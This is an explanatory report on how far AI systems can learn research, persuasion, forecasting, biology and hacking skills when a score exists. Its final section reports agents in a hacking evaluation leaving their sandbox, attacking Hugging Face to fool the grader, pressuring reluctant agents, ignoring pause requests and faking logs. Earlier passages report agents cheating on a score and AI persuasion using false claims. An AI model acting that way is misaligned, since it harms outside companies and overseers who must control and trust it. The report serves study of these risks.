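AI research matters to every side of the dispute because it could supply the skills that AI systems still lack. If AI systems can do most of the research themselves, they might discover how to train strategy and judgement, and the delay Reed expects could be short. If the research depends on judgement that nobody can score, the obstacle that keeps AI systems poor at politics also limits how fast they can improve themselves. Some AI research tasks have a clear score and others have hardly any, so researchers can also use them to see how much difference a score makes.

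### How much of the work has a score

In his debate with Dwarkesh Patel, Greenblatt argued that companies can turn much of AI research into practice exercises. For example, a model might have to train a system the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on eight chips and be scored on how quickly that system reaches a set level of accuracy. Other exercises could involve image classifiers, video generators or small adjustments to a much larger model.

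He thinks this research is in some ways better suited to AI training than mathematics is. Mathematicians often can't tell whether they are close to a proof, but someone trying to halve a training time can see when it has fallen by a quarter. Improvements also tend to compound. Twenty changes that each made training 5% more efficient would together make it about 2.7 times as efficient, if they didn't interfere with one another.

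Patel doubted that deep ideas would come this way. He said AI systems have found impressive counterexamples in mathematics but have done nothing like inventing group theory. He thought discovering scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power, took longer and cost more than speeding up a small training run. Greenblatt answered that ideas in machine learning are shallow compared with those in mathematics, and that scaling laws are quick to explain. He thought AI systems mostly lack a feel for details, such as which settings to use and which experiments are worth running.

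Patel then asked why the many researchers trying to build reasoning models in 2022 had not succeeded sooner. Greenblatt said they would have gone faster if they could have run every experiment without bugs, and that more computing power later made up for badly chosen settings. It is easy to train a model to find bugs, because a developer can plant a subtle fault in a training program and reward the model for spotting it. It is much harder to train a model to choose settings for a very large run, so his answer attributes part of the delay to a skill that companies may not be able to teach models.

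Greenblatt had been more cautious in April, in Redwood Research's post on software tasks. He judged that most research at AI companies was not easy to check, because the tests are expensive or take good judgement to choose and interpret.

| Part of AI research | How easy it is to check |
|---|---|
| Writing a faster version of a precisely specified experiment | Easy: compare its results with those of a slow version known to be correct |
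| Improving prompts or agent software | Easy if a good, cheap benchmark exists |
| Making the largest training runs more efficient | Hard: every test needs an expensive run |
| Building practice environments for models | Unclear: faults are hard to see, and nobody knows how much they matter |
| Choosing experiments and interpreting the results | Hard: it takes judgement |

He expected great skill at only the easily checked parts to speed up research moderately, until something else held it back. But he thought much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting work, so very fast AI engineers with mediocre judgement could make a large difference if people supplied the ideas. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a similar argument. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger,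 see what breaks and fix it.

### Decisions that allow few tries

Greenblatt considers decisions about large experiments the least checkable part of AI research. A company may get only a few tries at training a model near the largest size it can afford, and it has to decide exactly which changes to include. He thinks companies have partly avoided the problem by training smaller models than they could, which gives them more rounds to learn from. As a sign of this, he points out that a million tokens of output cost about $30 from GPT-4 and about $50 from Mythos, a modest rise for three years of supposedly rapid scaling. Training smaller models makes the research easier to check, but the final product performs somewhat worse.

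Small experiments can also mislead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that better methods made the first stage of training 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models, but 2.5 times as efficient for the largest. Some valuable improvements therefore barely show up in small models, and an AI system that practised only on small models might never learn to find them. Another possible explanation is that researchers looked for improvements suited to large models because they expected computing power to keep growing. In that case, AI systems might find more improvements suited to small models if they searched for them.

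Patel is more worried about what happens after a successful run, when the company can't quickly test whether its new model is better at politics or business. Greenblatt replies that the company could keep some unusual exercises out of training and test the model on them. He also has trouble naming any hard-to-check task on which models didn't improve a great deal between GPT-4 and Mythos.

That record would be more reassuring if companies had achieved it without outside help. Patel attributes much of the improvement to an industry worth tens of billions of dollars that collects human experts' judgement. Greenblatt thinks better methods mattered more, and estimates that companies spend ten or twenty times as much on computing power as on data. Patel answered that oil is also a small share of the economy, but the economy would stop without it. If Patel is right, an automated laboratory that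 tried to make five years of progress in one year would run short of expert judgement in the areas where its own tests were weakest.

### What developers report

Anthropic has published several measures of how well its Claude models do the company's own research. All of them rose quickly, but most rely on an AI model's judgment.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | What decided the score |
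|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3x (May 2025) | About 52x (April 2026) | A clock and correctness checks |
| How often Claude chose a better next step than a researcher had | 51% (model of November 2025) | 64% (model of April 2026) | A Claude model |
| Success in the most open-ended coding sessions | 26% (six months earlier) | 76% (May 2026) | A Claude model |
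| Share of AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Anthropic's own models |

The speed-up is the most objective result. Anthropic gives each new model the same training code and asks it to make the code as fast as possible without changing what it does. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speed-up. A person with several weeks would presumably get well beyond that, so the test doesn't show how Claude compares with the best human work. It is also weak evidence of how well Claude chooses what to investigate, because Anthropic fixes the goal and the measurement in advance.

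The comparison of next steps is closer to a test of judgement. Anthropic's researchers picked 129 moments in real sessions when a person had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed each model the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A Claude model that could see how the session ended then judged whether the model's choice or the person's was better. The 64% result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the people, because they had gone wrong at all of these moments. The improvement between models is more informative, but with only 129 moments, each percentage has a standard error of about four points.

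Anthropic also gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result also did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, which is the danger of relying on small experiments.

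The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed a scale for such measurements in June, along with a list of more than sixty tasks that make up AI research. "Leads" is the fifth of six levels on that scale, and means that the AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. Anthropic also says that people supervise the work Claude leads.

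A rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months needn't mean that research became much faster. If people spent no time at all on that 26% and worked at their old pace on the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI helps with the rest too, so the true gain may be larger, but Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In its March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain in output was somewhat lower.

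OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI's claim could therefore be true even if its systems are still short of judgement, especially as its definition leaves the choice of problem to people.

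### The same model with and without a score

In the summer of 2026, two independent groups of researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 on AI research. One group gave it a score to pursue and the other did not, and their results were very different.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave a model the central questions of two research papers written by people but not yet published, so it could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tables of data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The model had six days, $3,000 for running costs, and additional money for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded its attempts as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

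The model did all the engineering. It repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers, and its first ideas resembled those of the human researchers. But it dropped these ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, then presented the failures as findings. In one run it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

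The model consulted an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the graders later made. The model mostly responded by adding caveats and never started over with a new approach, although it finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

An AI reviewer that recognises bad research could supply the reward that this kind of work lacks and so help a company train research judgement directly. But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so the reviewer may reject everything. The model also failed to use the criticism effectively, which suggests that checking work in progress helps less when fixing each fault requires a new idea.

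Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach, and some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. To limit any bias, the team published its records where it could and repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited that model's ability to do AI research. Newer models also failed to design useful tests of AI ability in METR's November 2026 trial, which suggests the weakness has lasted.

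In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the same model a score. Teams of five agents tried to reduce ten faults in small open models, one fault at a time. The faults included deception, making up facts, and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents could see one another's results and keep trying for up to 48 hours.

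For each fault, the agents worked to improve results on three to five benchmarks. The score on a benchmark *b* was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{result after training} - \text{result before}}{\text{perfect result} - \text{result before}}$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. Because a geometric mean multiplies the shares together, a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, although its ordinary average would be 40%. To score above 0, the agents had to reduce the fault in every form tested. The researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further benchmark secret.

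On all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced almost all the faults in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck raised it. Even if all 150 methods had been equally good, the top score would typically have been about two and a half standard errors too high.

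Agents that began with a human researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own, with 30 runs of each kind. The agents' ideas were not very original. Nearly all their methods for making models stop agreeing with false beliefs were variations on one published approach. Good judgement about where to start seems to matter little when a bad idea takes half an hour to test and can be recognised by its score.

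The score also gave agents an incentive to cheat. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier result. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but the monitor might have missed agents that tried harder to hide it.

The two studies suggest that a score can make up for a lot of missing judgement, but they also differ in other ways. An agent reducing a known fault could test an idea in half an hour, while a good answer to an open research question may need days of work before there is anything to judge. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from fast feedback rather than the score itself. The successful study also covered only faults that somebody already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You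 Think* warns that errors in hard-to-supervise research may go unnoticed.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that faster AI progress may not depend on the open-ended skills they tested. If companies can make most of their progress by improving measurable scores, AI systems could speed it up a lot even if they still can't write a good research paper.

### Whether the improvement sustains itself

Automating research would not necessarily set off runaway progress. Ideas usually become harder to find as a field advances, so better AI researchers might only keep progress going at its old pace. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power. In their model, this happens if

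$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first factor is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is how much a developer can achieve with a given amount of computing power. The second factor is how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithmic efficiency improves.

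They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the first factor about 1. A tripling of efficiency corresponds to about seven points on Epoch AI's general capability index. If staff and computing power stopped growing, those seven points alone would have to triple research effort to keep progress at the same rate, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

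Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual increase from the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported. Anthropic's models had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit of AI to programmers was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Seven points would multiply research effort by about 1.8, well short of a tripling, so progress would slow if AI were the only thing improving.

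This estimate could be too high or too low. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it applies to people's tasks, which are only part of what research requires. But the recent rate of increase may be higher than the average over all 16 points. If the gain rose from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, for example, it grew by about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

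The calculation also leaves out the additional research that higher economic output can pay for. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this as a second feedback loop. The loop makes acceleration easier to achieve, though Cunningham and colleagues expect it to work more slowly.

Uneven skill could end an acceleration in AI research soon after it begins. Suppose that two stages of training each use half the computing power, and AI systems can improve only the stage that is easy to check. Even if that stage came to need almost no computing power, the whole process would be at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a "growth spurt", and expect these spurts because AI is likely to be better at some parts of research than others.

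Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to sustain itself. AI systems could therefore become rapidly better at code, mathematics and similar work while their political judgement improved slowly. They think this is more likely in the near term than rapid improvement at everything. This uneven improvement would be dangerous if checkable skill is enough for a catastrophe, and less so if takeover depends on the skills that improve slowly.

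The imbalance might not last. An AI system trying to improve a benchmark score could discover a way for models to learn from very few examples while they work. A model with that ability would still have to take part in some negotiations to become good at them, but perhaps far fewer than Reed assumes.

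## Comparisons with people: persuasion, forecasting and laboratory biology

An AI system that had to win people over and predict their reactions would need to be good at persuasion and forecasting. Parts of both skills are easy to score, even though they look like pure judgement, because researchers can measure how far an opinion moves and check whether a predicted event happens. Researchers have used such scores to compare AI systems with people who are very good at these skills. In laboratory biology, they have instead studied how much AI helps beginners, which matters mainly for misuse.

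In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that chance limits how well anyone can do in many fields, and that trained people are already close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, even a very advanced AI system would have little more foresight or influence than a skilled person. This is close to Barak and Edelman's view of long-term planning.

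### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. A person or an AI system then tried to persuade them in a text conversation of about 14 minutes, and they rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to.

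The table shows how far each group of people moved opinions, compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
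| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in their first two experiments and found no convincing evidence that any of them beat the AI average.

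The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of factual claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

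AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it supplies rather than from any special insight into people. But even without that advantage, it did as well as some of the best debaters in the world, so its choice of what to say can't have been much worse than theirs.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked for about ten minutes with AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and AI raised it by 21.3p. The sums were tiny, but the result shows that AI's lead extends beyond answers on a questionnaire.

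Whether participants felt that a persuader had lied or made things up also had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. This supports the view that the gap between producing results and judging them is itself dangerous. An AI system that had to convince a busy inspector of its safety could present more plausible claims than the inspector could check, and some would be wrong even if the system was not trying to deceive.

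### Whether developers could train persuasion

A developer could use measured opinion change or donations as a training reward. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour. If a session took 20 minutes, 100,000 scored conversations would cost about £400,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. One person's change of mind is a very noisy score, so training might need many more conversations. A developer also can't return a participant to their original opinion to try a different argument, but trying it on a similar person serves nearly the same purpose.

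The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the research, does not allow most of the transcripts to be released, partly because somebody could use them to train more persuasive models.

The researchers did no such training. They used models that companies had already released and told the models to rely on information, a strategy that had worked best in earlier research. If the companies had not trained these models to change political opinions, the result is a good example of transfer to a social skill. However, companies do train models on human ratings, which may reward answers for being convincing, so the models could have had some fairly direct practice at persuasion.

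Either way, it is hard to argue that AI skill at persuasion in general must lag because nobody can score it. The narrower claim would have to be that nobody can score the kinds of persuasion a takeover would need.

### How far a short conversation reaches

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, most of them about ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered questions about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

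This fading matters less when the persuader needs a single act than when they need lasting commitment. An official who gives a stranger access to a computer system can't undo the damage by having doubts a month later. A single payment or signature may be enough too. But a general who joins a conspiracy has to stay committed for months while colleagues argue the other side and discovery could mean prison. These experiments tested nothing like that, since the participants were volunteers talking to a stranger, with nothing to lose by agreeing.

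Repeated conversations might persuade better than a single one, though Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether they would sustain or add to the effect. An AI assistant that a minister consulted every day would have far more than 14 minutes, and would learn what the minister cares about. But the minister would also have advisers, who could check its claims and might use AI to do so. A rapid stream of facts is probably least effective on a group that has time to examine each one.

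Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, so the experiments do not quite refute it. Giving to charity costs money, but most donors presumably approve of giving. The experiments are stronger evidence against the prediction's rationale. AI moved opinions about 40% further than coached champions did, which could not have happened if trained people were already close to the limit of persuasion in this setting.

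### The forecasting tournaments

Forecasting is closer to what Bostrom calls strategizing, since planning requires predicting what other people will do. In early 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of leading bots on 99 questions about subjects from business to geopolitics. The bots are language models with extra software that finds news and combines several estimates. Their team scored −1.25, where 0 is a draw, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.03. When forecasters were scored individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

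The seasonal Metaculus Cup is open to people and bots. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. In July, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning that cup at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Luck plays a large part in a single tournament, and the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best.

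Other evidence also suggests that AI has roughly caught up with people at forecasting, though people disagree about how to interpret it. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the forecasters with the best records. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and acknowledged that the comparison grows less reliable with time.

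Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. It also suggests that AI systems may be copying prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. The systems have access to market prices on some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

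In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had reliably beaten the market price by August. This is a good reason to doubt that AI systems add much to the information already in the price. But the superforecasters had not reliably beaten it either, so the result is only weak evidence of a difference in forecasting skill between them and AI systems.

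Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has therefore held so far, because bots have matched the best human forecasters but not clearly outperformed them. It may soon fail if the bots keep improving as they did between 2025 and 2026. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, lists the essay's claims about forecasting and persuasion among those that evidence has disproved or soon will. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass top human forecasters rather than level off near them.

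In Mounk's 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan repeated his broader claim that AI will take decades to transform the world. That could be true even if both predictions turn out wrong, because a superhuman persuader would still have to reach people who are willing to talk to it.

Research on human forecasters gives some reason to think forecasting can improve. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away. Barak and Edelman may be right that forecasts become less reliable further into the future, but if skill alone can extend their useful range fivefold among people, a forecaster better than any person might extend it further.

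### From predicting events to choosing actions

A forecasting company can practise in a way that no person can. It gives its system only the information available before some past date, compares the forecast with what happened, changes the system's instructions and tries again. Each attempt starts afresh, which is not possible with a real election. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome often leaks into such tests, which could let a system score well by finding the answer instead of predicting it. Live tournaments avoid this problem, so the recent results suggest that at least some of the skill is real.

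Speed seems to matter a great deal in forecasting too. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a human forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, concludes that hard-to-quantify judgement matters less than the author once thought. People often rely on such judgement because proper research would take too long, whereas AI can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. But speed can replace judgement only where there is plenty to read, and an AI system trying to predict whether a particular colonel will betray it may find almost nothing relevant.

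Planning also requires a harder kind of forecast than predicting whether something will happen, as forecasters do in a tournament. A planner needs to compare what will happen if they act with what will happen if they don't. Only one of these futures occurs, so nobody can fully score the comparison. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on "if" questions about a year before the article appeared and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. When it was published, experts at the institute still thought AI was behind top superforecasters on "if" questions.

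Researchers at the institute are trying to make the problem checkable with Freeciv, a copy of the strategy game Civilization. They can load a saved game, change one decision and see how the rest of the game differs. A developer could use the same method to train a system to predict the effects of its own actions. It is unclear whether that skill would carry over to a real government, and Reed raises the same question about every simulation.

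Forecasters also struggle when the world stops resembling the past. Both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, possibly because they start from how often similar things have happened before. An attempted takeover would have no close precedent. The tournaments are therefore strong evidence that AI can learn to forecast ordinary political events, but much of the case for delay is unaffected, because it concerns judging the effects of one's own actions in a situation nobody has seen before.

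### Beginners in a laboratory

Biology shows the opposite pattern, with excellent scores on written tests and disappointing results in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet. Nobody received scientific guidance, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

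Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Even if ten people with AI had finished, twice as many as without it, the difference could plausibly have been due to chance.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, which suggests that it helped them work out what to do next.

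Leading models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting. Such tests provide a clear question and all the relevant facts, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand. The models often gave wrong answers when a task called for specific technical recommendations. Over the eight weeks, the people who used AI came to see it as less helpful, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

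The trial is evidence against a simple version of the argument from misuse, in which a model that answers expert questions makes its user an expert. It is weaker evidence about the threats that Anthropic's thresholds describe, because a group with trained staff would not need help with the basics. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and both the models and people's ability to use them have improved since.

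Some political tasks are easier to check than some scientific ones. A developer can find out in about 14 minutes whether a model has changed somebody's opinion. Hong and colleagues scheduled up to 156 hours of work per person to learn whether a model's advice had made somebody competent in a laboratory. Judged by the time needed to check results, short-term persuasion is much easier to train than practical help with biology. This weakens both the argument that AI will be slow to learn how to influence people and the argument that technical knowledge alone will soon enable beginners to make biological weapons.

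## Cyberattacks in tests and on real systems

Hacking is the clearest case of a dangerous skill that developers can train with a score, because an attempt to break into a computer often succeeds or fails within minutes, while a mistake in a laboratory may take weeks to come to light. A developer sets up a copy of flawed software and hides a string of characters, called a flag, where only an intruder should be able to read it. An agent that returns the flag earns the reward. If the agent wrecks the copy, the developer deletes it and starts another, so thousands of agents can practise at once without harming anyone.

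Models also seem to learn hacking from practice at ordinary programming. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, attributes a dramatic increase in models' hacking ability to better coding (Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*). Finding a flaw means reading a lot of code and working out how it could go wrong, which programmers also do when they fix bugs. If Ji is right, the skill did transfer, but from one checkable task to a closely related one.

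A flag shows only that an agent got the answer, not whether the agent used the intended method, whether a defender would have noticed, or whether the target was worth attacking.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a harder test than finding a single flag. The test, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours.

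| Model | When AISI reported the result | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |

On average, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps and the earlier Mythos Preview completed 22. With only ten attempts per model, the difference between 3 and 6 completions could be luck, but the improvement over Opus 4.6 is less likely to be. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

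A model that already succeeds at most steps of a long attack could double its completion rate with a modest gain in reliability. If each of 32 steps had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of completing all of them would be *p*<sup>32</sup>. A model would then need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to complete 30% of attempts, and at 98.4% to complete 60%. Real steps differ a lot in difficulty, so this calculation is only illustrative.

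AISI's test network has no security staff watching it, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. By the same arithmetic, a model that now finishes 60% of its attempts would finish only about 12% if each step had a 5% chance of being detected and detection ended the attack. With a 1% chance per step, it would finish about 43%. AISI says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it plans to add active defences to future tests.

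AISI also tests models on shorter tasks that each require a particular hacking skill. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses these tasks to estimate time horizons, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

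The direction of the trend is clear, but the latest models' time horizons are uncertain. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. To keep results comparable over time, it also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which makes newer models look weaker than they are. But AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's tests of ordinary software work, which is consistent with cyberattack and software skills improving together.

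OpenAI's ratings rose quickly over the same period. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a launch as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution, according to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. On 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still said only that its Astra-class models "may have cyber-critical capabilities". On 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level, which concerns attacks on well-defended real systems, so completing AISI's undefended simulation would not be enough to reach it.

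### How agents under test broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company without anyone asking them to. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag hacking exercises. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but many found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

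OpenAI let three outside investigators study the agents' messages and reasoning for six days at its offices. They describe what they found in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Ryan Greenblatt already expected score-seeking to become dangerous when he began the investigation. Wijk and Cotra work for METR.

The attack began with exercises that may have had no solution. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also check how they got each flag. So they looked for ways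 to fool the grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the grader worked.

The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks days earlier by submitting what they already had. OpenAI says the agents did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

About 1,200 agents used the board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents active on the board took part, although they recognised it was unethical and outside their task.

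The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and many recipients passed parts of their work to others. The agents developed rules for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The agents also recruited others that had little budget left, asking them to run experiments that would almost certainly ruin their own scores, and pressured those that were reluctant.

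The agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none of them did.

OpenAI quotes two agents that read the board, judged the activity unethical or improper, and refused to take part. Another agent suggested sending a polite email to ask a dataset's owner for access, but a fellow agent rejected the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). But one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems dropped its objection when a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

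The agents engaged in a good deal of deception, but in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, they were trying to deceive the automatic grader. At least 20% of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of which appeared to be small trials. The investigators could have missed more skilful fakes.

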